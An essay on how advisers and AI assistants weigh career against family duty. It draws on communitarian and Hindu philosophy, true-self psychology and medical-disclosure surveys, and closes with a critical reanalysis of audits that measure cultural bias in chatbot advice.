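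Menkiti would give the eldest child little credit for a brilliant career that did nothing for anyone else. If the job paid for her parents' care, taking it could be one way of meeting her obligations. Gyekye would accept that she also owes it to herself to use her training. She could give her relatives this reason as a member of the community, because he thinks the community also benefits when its members develop their talents.

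The difference between the two accounts would also matter if her relatives told her that no real person leaves her parents. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Personhood* (2024), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, raises the worry that if personhood depends on a community's norms, the community can exclude people as arbitrarily as a country club does. Gyekye can say that the relatives are wrong about her, because her standing as a person never depended on them. Menkiti's defenders can say that by personhood he meant real ethical maturity, which the relatives may have misjudged, but they then need a standard of maturity that doesn't just repeat the relatives' opinion.

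Philosophers who know the same language and customs disagree about this. Kwasi Wiredu, like Gyekye a Ghanaian who wrote about Akan thought, independently reached much the same view as Menkiti. Gyekye admits it is unclear whether African traditions support radical communitarianism, the moderate version or neither.

### One's own dharma

The *Bhagavad Gita*, part of the Sanskrit epic the *Mahabharata*, begins with the warrior Arjuna refusing to fight a battle against relatives and teachers, although fighting is his duty. His charioteer, the god Krishna, tells him to fight, and much of his argument concerns *dharma*, a word that covers duty, right conduct and the order of the world. A person's own dharma depends on his nature and on his *varna*, one of four ranked classes. Krishna says it is better to carry out one's own dharma badly than someone else's well.

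In the Bhagavad Gita, Krishna places Arjuna's duty as a warrior above his concern for his family. Arjuna does not want to fight because he fears that killing his kinsmen will destroy the family and its dharma. If the eldest child were a surgeon, one reader might tell her that her own dharma is surgery, and another that it is a daughter's care for her parents. The verse tells her to follow her own dharma, but she still has to work out what that is.

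Krishna also teaches that people should act without attachment to the results. She can use this teaching to criticise her motives whichever choice she makes. She might be staying for her aunts' praise or leaving for the salary, and in either case she could do the same thing for a better reason.

Towards the end, Krishna tells Arjuna to think over everything he has heard and then do as he wishes. A few verses later, Krishna tells him to give up all dharmas and take refuge in him alone. Commentators have long disagreed about what Arjuna is meant to give up, but some devout readers have used the verse to justify putting God above the duties of their station. Elsewhere in the epic, Arjuna's eldest brother, Yudhishthira, says that conduct, not birth, makes someone a Brahmin, a member of the highest class. People who object to inherited duties can therefore quote the *Mahabharata* too.

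B. R. Ambedkar thought such reinterpretation would not be enough. He came from a caste that other Hindus treated as untouchable, and later led the drafting of India's constitution. In *Annihilation of Caste* (1936), he answered people who defended caste as a division of labour by arguing that it divides the labourers themselves into ranked groups and assigns them work by their parents' status, regardless of their abilities or preferences. He also criticised the *Gita* for giving the system a philosophical defence. His argument casts doubt on any appeal to a person's own nature, because a society that has never let someone try other work has little evidence of what her nature suits her for.

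Ambedkar told Hindus to stop treating the scriptures that supported caste as sacred, which was an external critique for anyone who revered those texts. But he also told his audience they need not borrow liberty, equality and fraternity from abroad, since they could find support for these principles in the *Upanishads*, ancient texts that Hindus also revere. Gandhi, who opposed untouchability, replied that caste had nothing to do with religion, but still defended the idea that people should follow their ancestral callings. Ambedkar became a Buddhist in 1956.

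Being the eldest is also a station a person is born into. The eldest child might ask why her parents' care falls to her. She may get on best with her mother or live nearest, or the family may never have considered asking her brother. She could accept that her parents need care and still object to how the family has divided it. Even if she were content with the arrangement, some feminist philosophers would ask whether that made it fair. If she weren't, she could talk to her brother before answering the employer.

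## Why do well-meaning advisers misread other people's deeper aims?

An adviser can misread the eldest child even if he has no philosophy of the self. He may be fond of her and try hard to keep his own opinions out of the conversation, but still conclude that deep down she wants what he would want for her. Psychologists have studied this habit by asking people which of a stranger's actions come from the stranger's "true self".

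### Finding one's own values in a stranger

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked people to explain why someone had changed. In their first study, 130 people imagined a man who differed from them in almost every way and read that his behavior had changed. In one story, some participants read that he used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, while others read about the reverse change. Other stories involved alcoholism, business practices and a deadbeat father, and a few had no moral content, such as one in which he came to prefer cats to dogs.

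Participants chose whether a man's change came from his true self ("the deepest, most essential aspect of his being"), his surface self ("the things that he learned from society or others"), or neither. They chose the true self more often when he had changed for the better.

Almost everyone would agree about which of those changes were for the better. For the second study, Newman and colleagues wrote eight stories, each about a change that would appeal more to one political side. Four described a conservative change, such as from atheism to religion or from promiscuity to monogamy, and four described a liberal one, such as from sexism to treating men and women as equals. The 201 participants rated how far something deep within the person had always been calling for the change. Liberals gave higher ratings to the liberal changes and conservatives to the conservative ones, although the effect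 was small.

Another of their stories concerned a man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but wants to sleep with other men. Liberals were more likely to see the desire as part of his true self, while conservatives were more likely to see the belief that way. He is in much the same position as Joe, the gay evangelical Christian whom Tiberius hesitated to advise. Both groups had read the same story, so their disagreement must have come from views they already held.

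Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, ran a preregistered repeat of the first two studies with 803 Americans and replicated both results. The table gives average ratings from the political study on a nine-point scale, where higher numbers mean the change came more from the true self.

| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
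| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Independents (160) | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The political effect was much larger than in the original study. One reason may be that participants in the original had to choose between "liberal" and "conservative", whereas Lee and Feldman also offered "independent" and "other", so those who still chose "liberal" or "conservative" probably had firmer convictions. American politics may also have become more divided by 2022, when Lee and Feldman collected their data.

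If advisers think as these participants did, one who tells the eldest child "your family is what you really care about" may be sincere. He is describing what he sees in her, but what he sees depends partly on what he admires, so he could be reporting his own values without realizing it. Because he has no hidden agenda, searching his conscience for one won't help him.

The habit affects other judgements too. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) connects it with how people judge what someone values, whether she is happy and whether she has shown weakness of will. Suppose the eldest child decides to take the job, then can't bring herself to leave. An adviser who admires ambition may call this weakness of will, while one who admires devotion may say she came to her senses.

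### Is this only an American habit?

The original participants might have seen people's true selves as good because they were optimists, or because Americans are used to thinking of a private self beneath the social one. De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues (2018) tested both explanations in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*.

Researchers first measured how low an opinion 280 Americans had of other people. Participants with a low opinion were more likely to expect a reformed character to return to his bad behaviour, but they were just as likely as the others to attribute his reform to his true self.

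De Freitas and colleagues ran another experiment without the phrase "true self", to check whether it is simply a compliment in American English. Some participants read about a professional assassin who decides to keep killing for money, but the next day a feeling that it is wrong leads him to look for other work. In another version, he decides to quit and then gives in to the money. He acts against his own decision in both versions, but participants were much more willing to call it weakness of will when he went back to killing. Earlier research had traced this difference to beliefs about the true self.

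The researchers gave the original stories to 133 people in the United States, 266 in Colombia, 170 in Singapore and 143 in Russia. Participants also completed 20 sentences beginning "I am", which coders sorted into independent and interdependent descriptions. As the researchers had expected, the Americans described themselves more independently than the other three groups. Even so, people in all four countries were more likely to attribute a change to the true self when it was for the better, and the size of this tendency did not differ reliably between countries.

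This is decent evidence that the habit exists outside the United States, but weaker evidence that it is equally strong everywhere. The participants outside the United States came from universities, and the researchers excluded 68 of the 170 Singaporeans for failing an attention check. When the researchers looked only at the good changes, the countries differed, with Americans attributing an average of 2.5 of the four to the true self and Colombians 1.7.

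In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, an online discussion of this research, one contributor objected that many anthropologists find the contrast between independent and interdependent cultures too broad to be worth discussing. The contributor also pointed out that evidence about the importance of moral traits shows only indirectly whether people everywhere distinguish a true self from the rest of the self.

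The wording of the first question also causes a problem for studying family duty, because it defines the surface self as what someone learned "from society or others". The Korean-born adolescents who saw helping at home as part of growing up had learned this from their families, so their duty would count as part of the surface self. Rosemont and Ames would reject the question altogether. But the definition can't explain the whole result, because the pattern was the same when participants rated how true the man was being to the deepest aspects of his being, a question that doesn't mention society.

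People don't always assume that a stranger's true self is good. In Lee and Feldman's data, 59 per cent of participants who read about a boss changing for the worse attributed the change to his true self, compared with only 44 per cent of those who read about a boss improving. Perhaps their own experience with bosses influenced their answers.

### Same habit, different values

De Freitas and colleagues used stories about topics such as terrorism and racism, on which most participants in the four countries presumably agreed. They did not repeat the political study abroad. But if people everywhere tend to see their own values in others, and those values differ, advisers in different places will make the same mistake and reach different conclusions, with one deciding that the eldest child's true self is committed to a career and another that it is committed to her parents.

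That inference goes beyond the experiments, because most of the stories set something good against something bad. The eldest child has to choose between two good things, and an adviser may well admire both. He would probably see the one he ranks higher as part of her true self, but the experiments did not test this.

Lee and Feldman also asked whether each change fitted society's norms. Participants who thought it did were slightly more likely to see it as reflecting the person's true self (most correlations were between .1 and .3). These correlations don't show that norms shaped the judgements, but they raise the possibility that advisers attribute their society's expectations, as well as their own convictions, to the people they advise.

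It isn't clear why people do this. Contributors to the journal club suggested that a good true self protects one's reputation, or that people are generally too optimistic about themselves. Someone in the Cognition and Culture discussion pointed out that people judge others the same way, which neither suggestion explains well. De Freitas and colleagues prefer to explain the pattern by *psychological essentialism*, the tendency to think that things have a hidden essence. When Americans read about a country with some good laws and some bad ones, they tended to say the good laws reflected its true essence.

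Moral traits may matter so much because people treat them as the core of a person. Strohminger and Nichols reported in 2014 that people think losing moral traits changes someone's identity more than losing memories or preferences does. FORRT's register of replications lists one successful replication of that research in its entry *The essential moral self*. An adviser who thinks the eldest child is about to act against a moral commitment may therefore feel that she is about to stop being herself, and he will press his point harder than he would over a change of taste.

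### What doctors assumed about patients

The people in these experiments judged strangers in very short stories, but doctors have had to make similar guesses about dying patients, and their guesses have changed completely. When Donald Oken surveyed American doctors in 1961, 90 per cent did not tell patients that they had cancer. When the survey was repeated in 1979, 97 per cent said it was their policy to tell them. By the 1990s, American medical ethics was built around *patient autonomy*, the principle that patients have a right to know the truth about their illness and to decide on their own treatment.

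Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, surveyed 800 people aged 65 or over at senior citizen centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Interviewers had the same background as the people they interviewed. They described a patient with incurable cancer that had spread, then asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, whether the doctor should tell the patient that he or she would probably die, and who should mainly decide about life-prolonging machines. The figures are percentages of each group.

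| | Tell the patient about the cancer | Tell the patient that death is likely | Patient should decide about life support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European American | 87 | 69 | 65 |
| African American | 88 | 63 | 60 |
| Mexican American | 65 | 48 | 41 |
| Korean American | 47 | 35 | 28 |

Fifty-seven per cent of Korean Americans and 45 per cent of Mexican Americans wanted the family to decide about life support. In every group, at least 90 per cent thought the doctor should tell the family the truth, so the groups disagreed mainly about whether the doctor should also tell the patient.

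Ethnic group predicted the answers better than age, education, income or religion did, but it would have been a poor guide to any particular respondent. Going by the percentages in the table, a doctor who assumed that all 800 wanted the patient to decide about life support would have been wrong about 52 per cent of them. Learning about their cultures would have helped him a little. If he had known each group's most common answer and assumed that everyone in the group shared it, he would have been wrong about 43 per cent. He would have misjudged 35 per cent of the European Americans and 55 per cent of the Mexican Americans, whose most common answer was the family.

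Opinions within groups also differed by age, income or religion. Among Korean Americans, 25 per cent of those aged 81 or over wanted the patient told about the cancer, compared with 52 per cent of those who were younger. Among Mexican Americans, the figure was 93 per cent for those with incomes of at least $10,000 a year and 61 per cent for the rest. Among European Americans, 81 per cent of Protestants and 61 per cent of the others favoured telling the patient that death was likely.

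A doctor also could not safely infer one preference from another. Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with "Anglos" were more likely to want the patient told about the cancer (83 per cent compared with 60), but no more likely to want the patient to decide about life support. A doctor who inferred "American" views from a patient's fluent English would have been right more often about disclosure than about who should make that decision.

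The survey questions were about "the patient", and someone who would spare an imaginary patient bad news might want to know everything about her own illness. The respondents were volunteers at senior centres in one county, and older Korean Americans today may answer differently. Still, a principle meant to respect patients' wishes did not match the wishes many respondents expressed.

Blackhall and colleagues write that insisting on patient autonomy against a patient's deepest values may be another form of "doctor knows best". A doctor who tells a Korean American patient "You have a right to know, and surely you want to" may be judging her wish to leave the matter to her son by values that aren't hers. Her son may also be guessing at what she wants when he asks the doctor to keep quiet for her sake. He may be describing how he would like to face death himself, or how he can bear to watch her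 face it.

### Offering the truth

In *Offering Truth* (1993), the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman discusses families who ask doctors not to tell a relative that she has cancer. He proposes that the doctor find out what the patient already understands and ask how much more she wants to know, rather than force the diagnosis on her or conceal it. She may want every detail, or only enough to follow the treatment, or she may tell the doctor to talk to her son. Blackhall and colleagues cite Freedman when they recommend that doctors ask patients whether they want to receive information and make decisions, or would prefer their families to handle both.

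With this approach, the doctor asks a Korean American grandmother instead of guessing whether she is typical of her group or whether her children understand her. It also respects her autonomy if she hands the decision to her son because she trusts him with it.

Asking a patient how much she wants to know isn't entirely neutral, however. Blackhall and colleagues describe family-centred decision-making in which only the family is responsible for hearing bad news. A patient who expects this may feel that the doctor was wrong to ask her. The question also suggests that the news is bad, since doctors rarely ask how much people want to know when it is good. A doctor could reduce this problem by asking before the tests, when he has nothing to conceal.

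Like the eldest child, she may answer differently depending on who is listening, so the doctor would do better to use a professional interpreter than her son. He should also ask her again later, because people can change their minds as an illness develops.

Clinical advice here generally recommends asking everyone, whatever their background. Jill Klessig, a doctor who surveyed patients from seven ethnic groups about life support, warns colleagues never to assume that patients will respond in a particular way because of their ethnicity. A training course described in the Catholic Health Association's *Care Across Cultures* has doctors recognise their own cultural beliefs and biases before they learn about anyone else's. They then practise drawing out each patient's preferences and negotiating a solution that the patient, the family and the doctor can accept.

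The true-self experiments suggest this is a sensible order. A doctor who is sure that everyone wants the truth may take "I'd rather not know" as fear and keep asking until he gets a different answer. Another who is sure that families should protect the dying may accept the same words too quickly.

The eldest child's adviser could make a similar offer. He could ask whether she wants his opinion about what matters most or only help comparing the two contracts, and whether anyone else is making the decision with her. If she wants only the help, he can leave out his theory about her true self.

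### A standard interview

Psychiatrists can ask in a more elaborate way, using the 16-question Cultural Formulation Interview. It appears in DSM-5 (2013), the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The clinician asks patients how they would describe the problem in their own words, how they would describe it to family or friends, what troubles them most about it, and what they think is causing it. Later questions cover what makes the problem better or worse, how they have coped, what help they have sought, and what help they and the people close to them think would be useful.

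In one question, the clinician asks which aspects of the patient's background or identity matter most to them. A clinician who knew only that a woman came from Lima might try to explain her through Peruvian culture. If he asked, she might say that what matters is being a mother, or a Pentecostal, or the first in her family to go to university. In the last question, he says that doctors and patients may misunderstand each other because of their backgrounds, and asks whether this worries her.

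The adviser would learn a lot from these questions about how the eldest child sees her situation, but not whether she puts her career or her parents first.

Roberto Lewis-Fernández and colleagues published the main results of the interview's field trial in 2017, covering 318 patients and 75 clinicians in Canada, India, Kenya, the Netherlands, Peru and the United States. Patients and clinicians generally found the interview practical, acceptable and useful. Clinicians had more doubts about its practicality, but these eased after their first interview, and later interviews took less time.

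These results answer the worry that patients would find the questions intrusive or that busy clinicians would not put up with them. But the trial mainly measured what people thought of the interview. It did not test whether clinicians who used it understood their patients' priorities better than colleagues who did not, and patients can like an interview even when the clinician has misunderstood them.

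### Who wants the family involved?

More recent research has also found large differences between people in the same country. In *Who Decides: Me or We?* (2018), Alden and colleagues surveyed about 290 middle-aged city-dwellers in each of seven countries: Australia, China, India, Malaysia, South Korea, Thailand and the United States. Respondents read about illnesses ranging from minor to serious and said how much they would want their families to take part in the decisions.

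In all seven countries, people who wanted a larger role in medical decisions wanted their families to have a smaller one. In five of them, people who saw themselves as more interdependent wanted their families more involved. The researchers concluded that doctors should avoid stereotypes about East and West, because a meaningful number of people in every country wanted to take part in these decisions themselves. The survey was online and asked about imagined illnesses, so respondents' wishes might change if they became seriously ill.

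The first result fits a little awkwardly with Kağıtçıbaşı's view that people can govern their own actions while staying close to others. It doesn't refute that view, because a woman may be devoted to her family and still prefer that her brothers not be involved in her chemotherapy.

Researchers can also miss the family's role when the choices they offer leave it out. *Cultural Differences in Patients' Preferences for Paternalism*, which compares Mexican and American patients, defines paternalism as the doctor having most of the control over decisions, and autonomy as the patient having most of it. Neither definition fits a patient who wants her daughter to decide. Blackhall and colleagues listed the family as a separate answer, and it was the most common one in two of their four groups.

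The eldest child's mother may be one of these patients. If she expects her daughter to speak to the doctors and decide about her treatment, the job abroad would interfere with that as well as with cooking and company. Her daughter would have good reason to ask her about this before deciding whether to take the job.

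## Do AI assistants put self-fulfilment before duty?

An AI assistant that assumes everyone wants the same thing from a career could repeat that assumption to everyone who asks about a job abroad, while a doctor who assumes every patient wants the whole truth can misjudge only the patients he sees. The companies that make these assistants have published how they want them to treat users' aims, and researchers have begun to test the advice the assistants give.

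### What the developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its assistant, Claude, and plays a large part in Claude's training. Anthropic wants Claude to consider a user's "final goals", the deeper motives behind a request, as well as what she immediately wants. In its example, a programmer who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work. That guess is safe because almost anyone fixing a bug wants the same. The eldest child's message about a job offer contains no comparable clue to whether she puts her career or her parents first.

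Anthropic tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also tells Claude to respect people's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", and to care about their long-term wellbeing without imposing its own idea of what is good for them.

An assistant that followed these instructions would be slow to tell the eldest child what she really cares about. The instructions give less guidance on whose decision it is. Claude acts on behalf of its "principals", who include the user, and is supposed to take other people's interests into account. The eldest child would normally be a principal, while her parents would only be people whose interests Claude takes into account, even if she thinks all three of them are making the decision together.

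The counterpart for ChatGPT is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company keeps revising. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post about an earlier version, OpenAI says its models should help users make "their own best decisions". The models should avoid steering users with an agenda, but they should also try to understand users' goals and give critical feedback when appropriate. An adviser who challenges the eldest child by appealing to her own commitments is trying to do both, and he can succeed only if he understands those commitments correctly.

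OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" at how to behave when nobody has specified a preference. Defaults mostly concern things like tone, format and objectivity, and users can change many of them by asking. A default guess about someone's deeper aim is harder to correct, because she may not notice the guess. OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation.

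None of these passages tells an assistant to put a career before a family. They give a lot of weight to the user's own decision, but she can decide to stay with her family. Both companies also admit that their models don't always behave as intended, so the advice the models give is better evidence than these passages.

### An audit in ten countries

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each ending with "What should I do?" The dilemmas included an arranged marriage, a husband who wants his wife to give up work, and a manager who is making a mistake. Another is almost identical to the eldest child's dilemma. The writer has a career opportunity abroad, ageing parents, and younger siblings who can't manage alone. The relatives say it is the eldest's duty to stay. The parents say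 they will be fine, but the writer can see that they are struggling.

The audit covered Brazil, China, Germany, India, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The American prompts were in English and did not mention a country. For each of the other nine countries, the models received every dilemma three times: in the country's language, in that language with a country label such as "I am from India", and in English with the label. The models gave 840 replies in total.

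Two other language models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, rated each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. Jeripity Venkata averaged the two ratings, then subtracted an "anchor", a number from 1 to 5 that came from the World Values Survey and was meant to represent the values of people in that country. A positive result meant that the advice was more individualist than the anchor.

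On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the anchors. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. Nigeria had the largest gap, at +1.85. Only Japan's was negative, at −0.43, and Jeripity Venkata concluded that the models were relying on an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. Jeripity Venkata also concluded that, in general, all three assistants give Western, individualist advice to people whose societies put family, community and authority first.

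This would be strong evidence about default guesses if the anchors measured what they were supposed to measure.

### What the anchors measured

The audit identifies its survey questions by number. The table compares its descriptions of them with the wording in the World Values Survey questionnaire.

| Dilemmas | Question | The audit's description | The survey's question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
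| Leaving a degree the parents chose; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor | Q71 | Authority | How much confidence people have in the government |
| A wife's career | Q75 | Gender roles | How much confidence people have in universities |
| Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage | Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing |
| The eldest child's job abroad; reporting a relative's wrongdoing | Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
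| Seeing a therapist; missing a religious event for work | Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in people's lives |

Only the last description is right, so eight of the ten dilemmas have the wrong anchor. For example, the audit compared the advice on the eldest child's dilemma with people's views on women in business.

The anchors suggest that the mistake probably affects the data used in the calculations, not just the question numbers. On "gender roles", Germany's anchor is 2.09 and Nigeria's is 2.40, which would make Germans more traditional than Nigerians. On "divorce", the anchors would make the United States more traditional than India. These results are strange for attitudes to women and marriage, but would be less strange if the data measured confidence in universities and respect for authority.

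The scale is also a problem. Jeripity Venkata reports converting each country's average answer to a scale that runs from the lowest possible answer to the highest. On that scale, Germany's 5.00 on Q31 would mean that every German surveyed strongly disagreed that men make better executives, and Mexico's 5.00 on Q71 that no Mexican surveyed had any confidence in the government.

The World Values Survey's own counts confirm that the audit's figures don't follow from its stated method alone. The 2,579 Americans who answered Q71 averaged 2.92 on a scale from 1 (a great deal of confidence) to 4 (none at all). The stated method converts this to about 3.56, but the audit has 4.10. For confidence in universities in Germany, the survey's counts give about 2.30, and the audit has 2.09. Sampling weights might explain the small difference for Germany, but they could hardly explain the one for the United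 States.

The audit may have stretched each question's scale so that the lowest of the ten countries scored 1 and the highest scored 5. That fits Q71 and Q45, which have countries at both ends of the scale. The other three questions have a country at only one end, so the method remains unclear. Any such stretching would exaggerate the differences between countries.

About nine-tenths of the contrast between Nigeria and Japan comes from these anchors, and the rest from the models' advice. Averaged over all the prompts, the advice scored 3.91 for Nigeria and 3.68 for Japan, a difference of 0.23. The anchors averaged 2.05 and 4.11, a difference of 2.06.

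The same arithmetic contradicts the audit's claim that India has the second-largest gap. It reproduces the published figures for Nigeria, India and Japan, but gives gaps of 1.19 for Russia, 1.16 for China and 0.89 for Brazil, all larger than India's 0.82.

The same survey had better questions, including ones on caring for parents, making them proud, and whether obedience is an important quality in a child. But using them would not make the +0.76 gap valid, because a judge's rating of advice and an average survey answer don't share a unit. Even a gap of zero would not show that the advice suited the country.

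### What the ratings still show

The judges' ratings do not depend on the anchors. The table gives the average for the English prompts, which were identical except for the sentence naming a country. Each figure is based on 30 replies.

| Country named in the prompt | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Germany | 4.40 |
| None | 4.23 |
| Brazil | 4.02 |
| Russia | 3.85 |
| Nigeria | 3.78 |
| South Korea | 3.77 |
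| China | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 3.50 |
| India | 3.05 |

When the prompt did not name a country, the judges found the advice clearly individualist. When it did, the average rating fell to 3.71, and only the average for India was close to balanced. This suggests that the models give individualist advice by default and adjust it when told where someone is from.

The audit used English for Nigeria, so its unlabelled Nigerian prompts were identical to the American ones. The replies scored almost the same, 4.17 compared with 4.23, which means that a Nigerian and an American who did not mention their countries would have received much the same advice. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score to about 3.8.

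The Japanese result may also still partly hold. Advice to people who said they were Japanese was rated slightly less individualist than advice to people who said they were Nigerian, although far more Nigerians than Japanese say that making their parents proud is a main goal. The difference is small, and that goal is only one measure of how much people care about their families.

The language of the prompt mattered less. When both versions of a prompt included a country label, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, by about 0.14 points each. GPT-5.4 showed no reliable change.

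Adding the anchors back to the gaps that the audit reports for particular dilemmas also recovers the average ratings for five of them.

| Dilemma | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| A wife's career | 4.3 |
| Arranged marriage | 4.2 |
| Unhappy marriage | 3.9 |
| Missing a religious event for work | 3.2 |
| Challenging a manager | 3.1 |

The models favoured the individualist option more in some dilemmas than in others. Their advice was close to balanced when a professional opportunity clashed with a religious event, perhaps because the event takes place every year. It was also close to balanced in the dilemma about the manager, but the scale doesn't fit that dilemma well, because someone who keeps quiet at work may be deferring to authority or protecting her own career.

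For the eldest child's dilemma, the audit found a reliably positive gap, which puts the average rating above about 3.3. An average in that range could reflect either mildly or strongly individualist advice. All the replies are public, so a reader could count how many of the 84 replies to this dilemma told her to go.

### Following the user's wishes

Advice can be individualist without any guess about deeper aims. In the dilemma about the wife's career, the woman writes, "I do not want to give up my career," so a model that helps her keep it supports her stated goal. The student whose parents chose his degree says he wants to leave, and the person with severe anxiety says, "I genuinely need help." In these cases the writer already favors one side, although Jeripity Venkata describes the dilemmas as symmetric.

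The eldest child's dilemma is more balanced, because she doesn't say what she wants. But she says the job would transform her future and presents the duty as her relatives' view, so a reply that favoured the job might be following her emphasis. If she had written that she wanted these years with her mother, and that her colleagues called her foolish for refusing the job, the same model might have advised her to stay.

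The judges could not consider any of this, because they saw only the reply and the name of the person's country. A judge who read "Your career matters" could not tell whether the woman had said so first.

The two judges also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of .575, so one judge's ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in the other's. Averaging the two reduces random error but not a bias they share, and Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that both may have learned the same individualist habits as the models they were judging. The audit used no human raters. A panel from Nigeria might have rated as cold some advice that the judges rated as balanced, or been less bothered by the advice than the judges predicted.

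DeepSeek-V3 also rated how far each reply supported autonomy, which the judges' instructions did not define. These ratings were the highest in the audit: 4.64 for GPT-5.4, 4.62 for Claude and 4.37 for Gemini. A reply that told the eldest child "Only you can decide, and staying is a perfectly good choice" might well have scored 5. The ratings suggest that the models usually treat a dilemma as the user's to decide. This would make them poorly suited to someone whose family decides together, but it isn't the same as putting self-fulfilment before duty.

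Jeripity Venkata interprets the average family orientation rating of 2.77 as a sign that the advice pushes people away from family duty. But the instructions described 1 as strongly collectivist and 5 as strongly individualist, with no separate scale for family. If the ratings followed those instructions literally, an average of 2.77 is just below the midpoint of 3 and means the advice leaned slightly towards the family.

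### Choosing between ten answers

Rahman and Salam (2026), in *CCD-Bench*, avoided the problem of rating free-form advice by having models choose from prepared answers. They took 2,182 questions about everyday matters such as family, work and education, and had an OpenAI model write ten one-sentence answers to each. Each answer was meant to reflect one of ten groups of societies from GLOBE, an international study of culture and leadership. Human reviewers checked that each answer would seem reasonable within its group and did not name the group. Seventeen models then picked an answer to each question and explained their choice. The researchers varied the order of the answers so that position would not affect the results.

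All 17 models chose the Nordic answers more often than any other group's. On average, the Nordic answers received 20.2 per cent of the choices, compared with the 10 per cent expected for each group if the models had chosen at random. Claude Sonnet 4 chose them 30.6 per cent of the time. Answers for Eastern Europe and for the Middle East and North Africa each received under 6 per cent. The Nordic share was highest for questions about family, at 23.9 per cent.

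This is good evidence that the models share a preference, but it doesn't look like simple individualism. The answers written for English-speaking societies received only 11.3 per cent, slightly less than those for sub-Saharan Africa. Loyalty to family and other close groups also appeared in 38 per cent of the models' explanations, more often than any other GLOBE value. Rahman and Salam describe the favoured advice as egalitarian and focused on consensus and achievement. A model giving such advice might tell the eldest child to hold a family meeting and share out the care, which wouldn't clearly put either her career or her parents first.

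The "Nordic" answers may also poorly represent Nordic people's views, because a model wrote them from a description of the region's values. It may have written more agreeable sentences for that group than for others. All the questions were in English, and the models were choosing what to recommend in general, not advising a particular person who had described her life.

### Advice outside the laboratory

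According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, Anthropic's 2025 study *Values in the wild* analysed about 308,000 real conversations with Claude and found that Claude expressed values in roughly 35 per cent of exchanges, with an emphasis on personal autonomy and enabling individuals.

Real conversations show how people use an assistant better than invented dilemmas do. But we can't tell from a count of expressed values whether Claude guessed at anyone's priorities. If the eldest child has decided to stay and Claude helps her plan her mother's care, Claude may express the value of enabling her even though it never challenges her.

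In Asia Times, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin describes an Indonesian friend who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, about a family dispute. ChatGPT advised him, in fluent Indonesian, to put his own preferences first, communicate directly, and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. The friend felt that something was off. Barkin traces the advice to American assumptions, though an American might have found it harsh too.

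Barkin then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about several Indonesian concepts, including *malu*. The word is often translated as "shame", but anthropologists describe it as an awareness of one's place among other people. Someone might feel it when speaking out of turn in front of elders. The models mentioned this social side when Barkin asked for a definition, but they treated *malu* as a private emotion when he only used the word in a scenario. One reply recommended self-reflection and building confidence.

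This is the mistake of reading a familiar meaning into someone else's word. If the eldest child wrote that she would feel *malu* about leaving her parents, she would be describing what she owed them, but an assistant might offer to help her overcome the feeling. Barkin's long experience of Indonesia lets him notice things that an AI judge might miss, but his experiments are small and depend on his own reading of the replies. A stronger test would be to have Indonesians of different ages and religions read the replies without knowing which model wrote them or what Barkin expected.

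### Possible causes

Barkin blames the models' training text. About 90 per cent of the training text for Llama 2, an openly released Meta model, was in English, and he thinks the large commercial models draw on similar sources. Jeripity Venkata adds that self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts in English tend to be individualist. A model trained on thousands of posts urging people to live their own lives may give the eldest child the same advice.

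English text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models in CCD-Bench preferred the answers for Nordic societies to those for English-speaking ones. The language of a text is also only a rough guide to its values, since Nigerian church websites and Indian newspapers are often in English.

The people who rate models' replies during training may also have an influence. Developers use their ratings to make some kinds of reply more likely, and if most raters come from individualist societies, they may prefer replies that encourage independence. Users' reactions could later have the same effect. Jeripity Venkata suggests both possibilities but offers no data on who the raters were or which replies they preferred.

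Others point to the developers' written principles. A commentary in Lawfare calls Anthropic's constitution "aggressively 'WEIRD'" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) because it emphasises privacy, self-determination and individual wellbeing. But the constitution can't explain the audit's results for Claude, because Anthropic published it in January 2026 and the audited version of Claude dates from September 2025. Earlier principles may have had some effect, and Jeripity Venkata mentions a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. However, GPT-5.4 scored almost the same as Claude under a different company's rules, so the explanation need not be specific to Anthropic.

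Rahman and Salam found that models from the same developer tended to make similar choices, while the developer's country mattered less. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen fell into different groups, and both chose the Nordic answers most often. Barkin cites research in which Chinese models were more likely than Western ones to recommend silence or indirect language in a disagreement at work. The two findings are compatible, because a model may choose one kind of answer from a list and write another kind without one. Models from the same developer share training text, raters and principles, so the similarity of their choices doesn't show which of these causes it.

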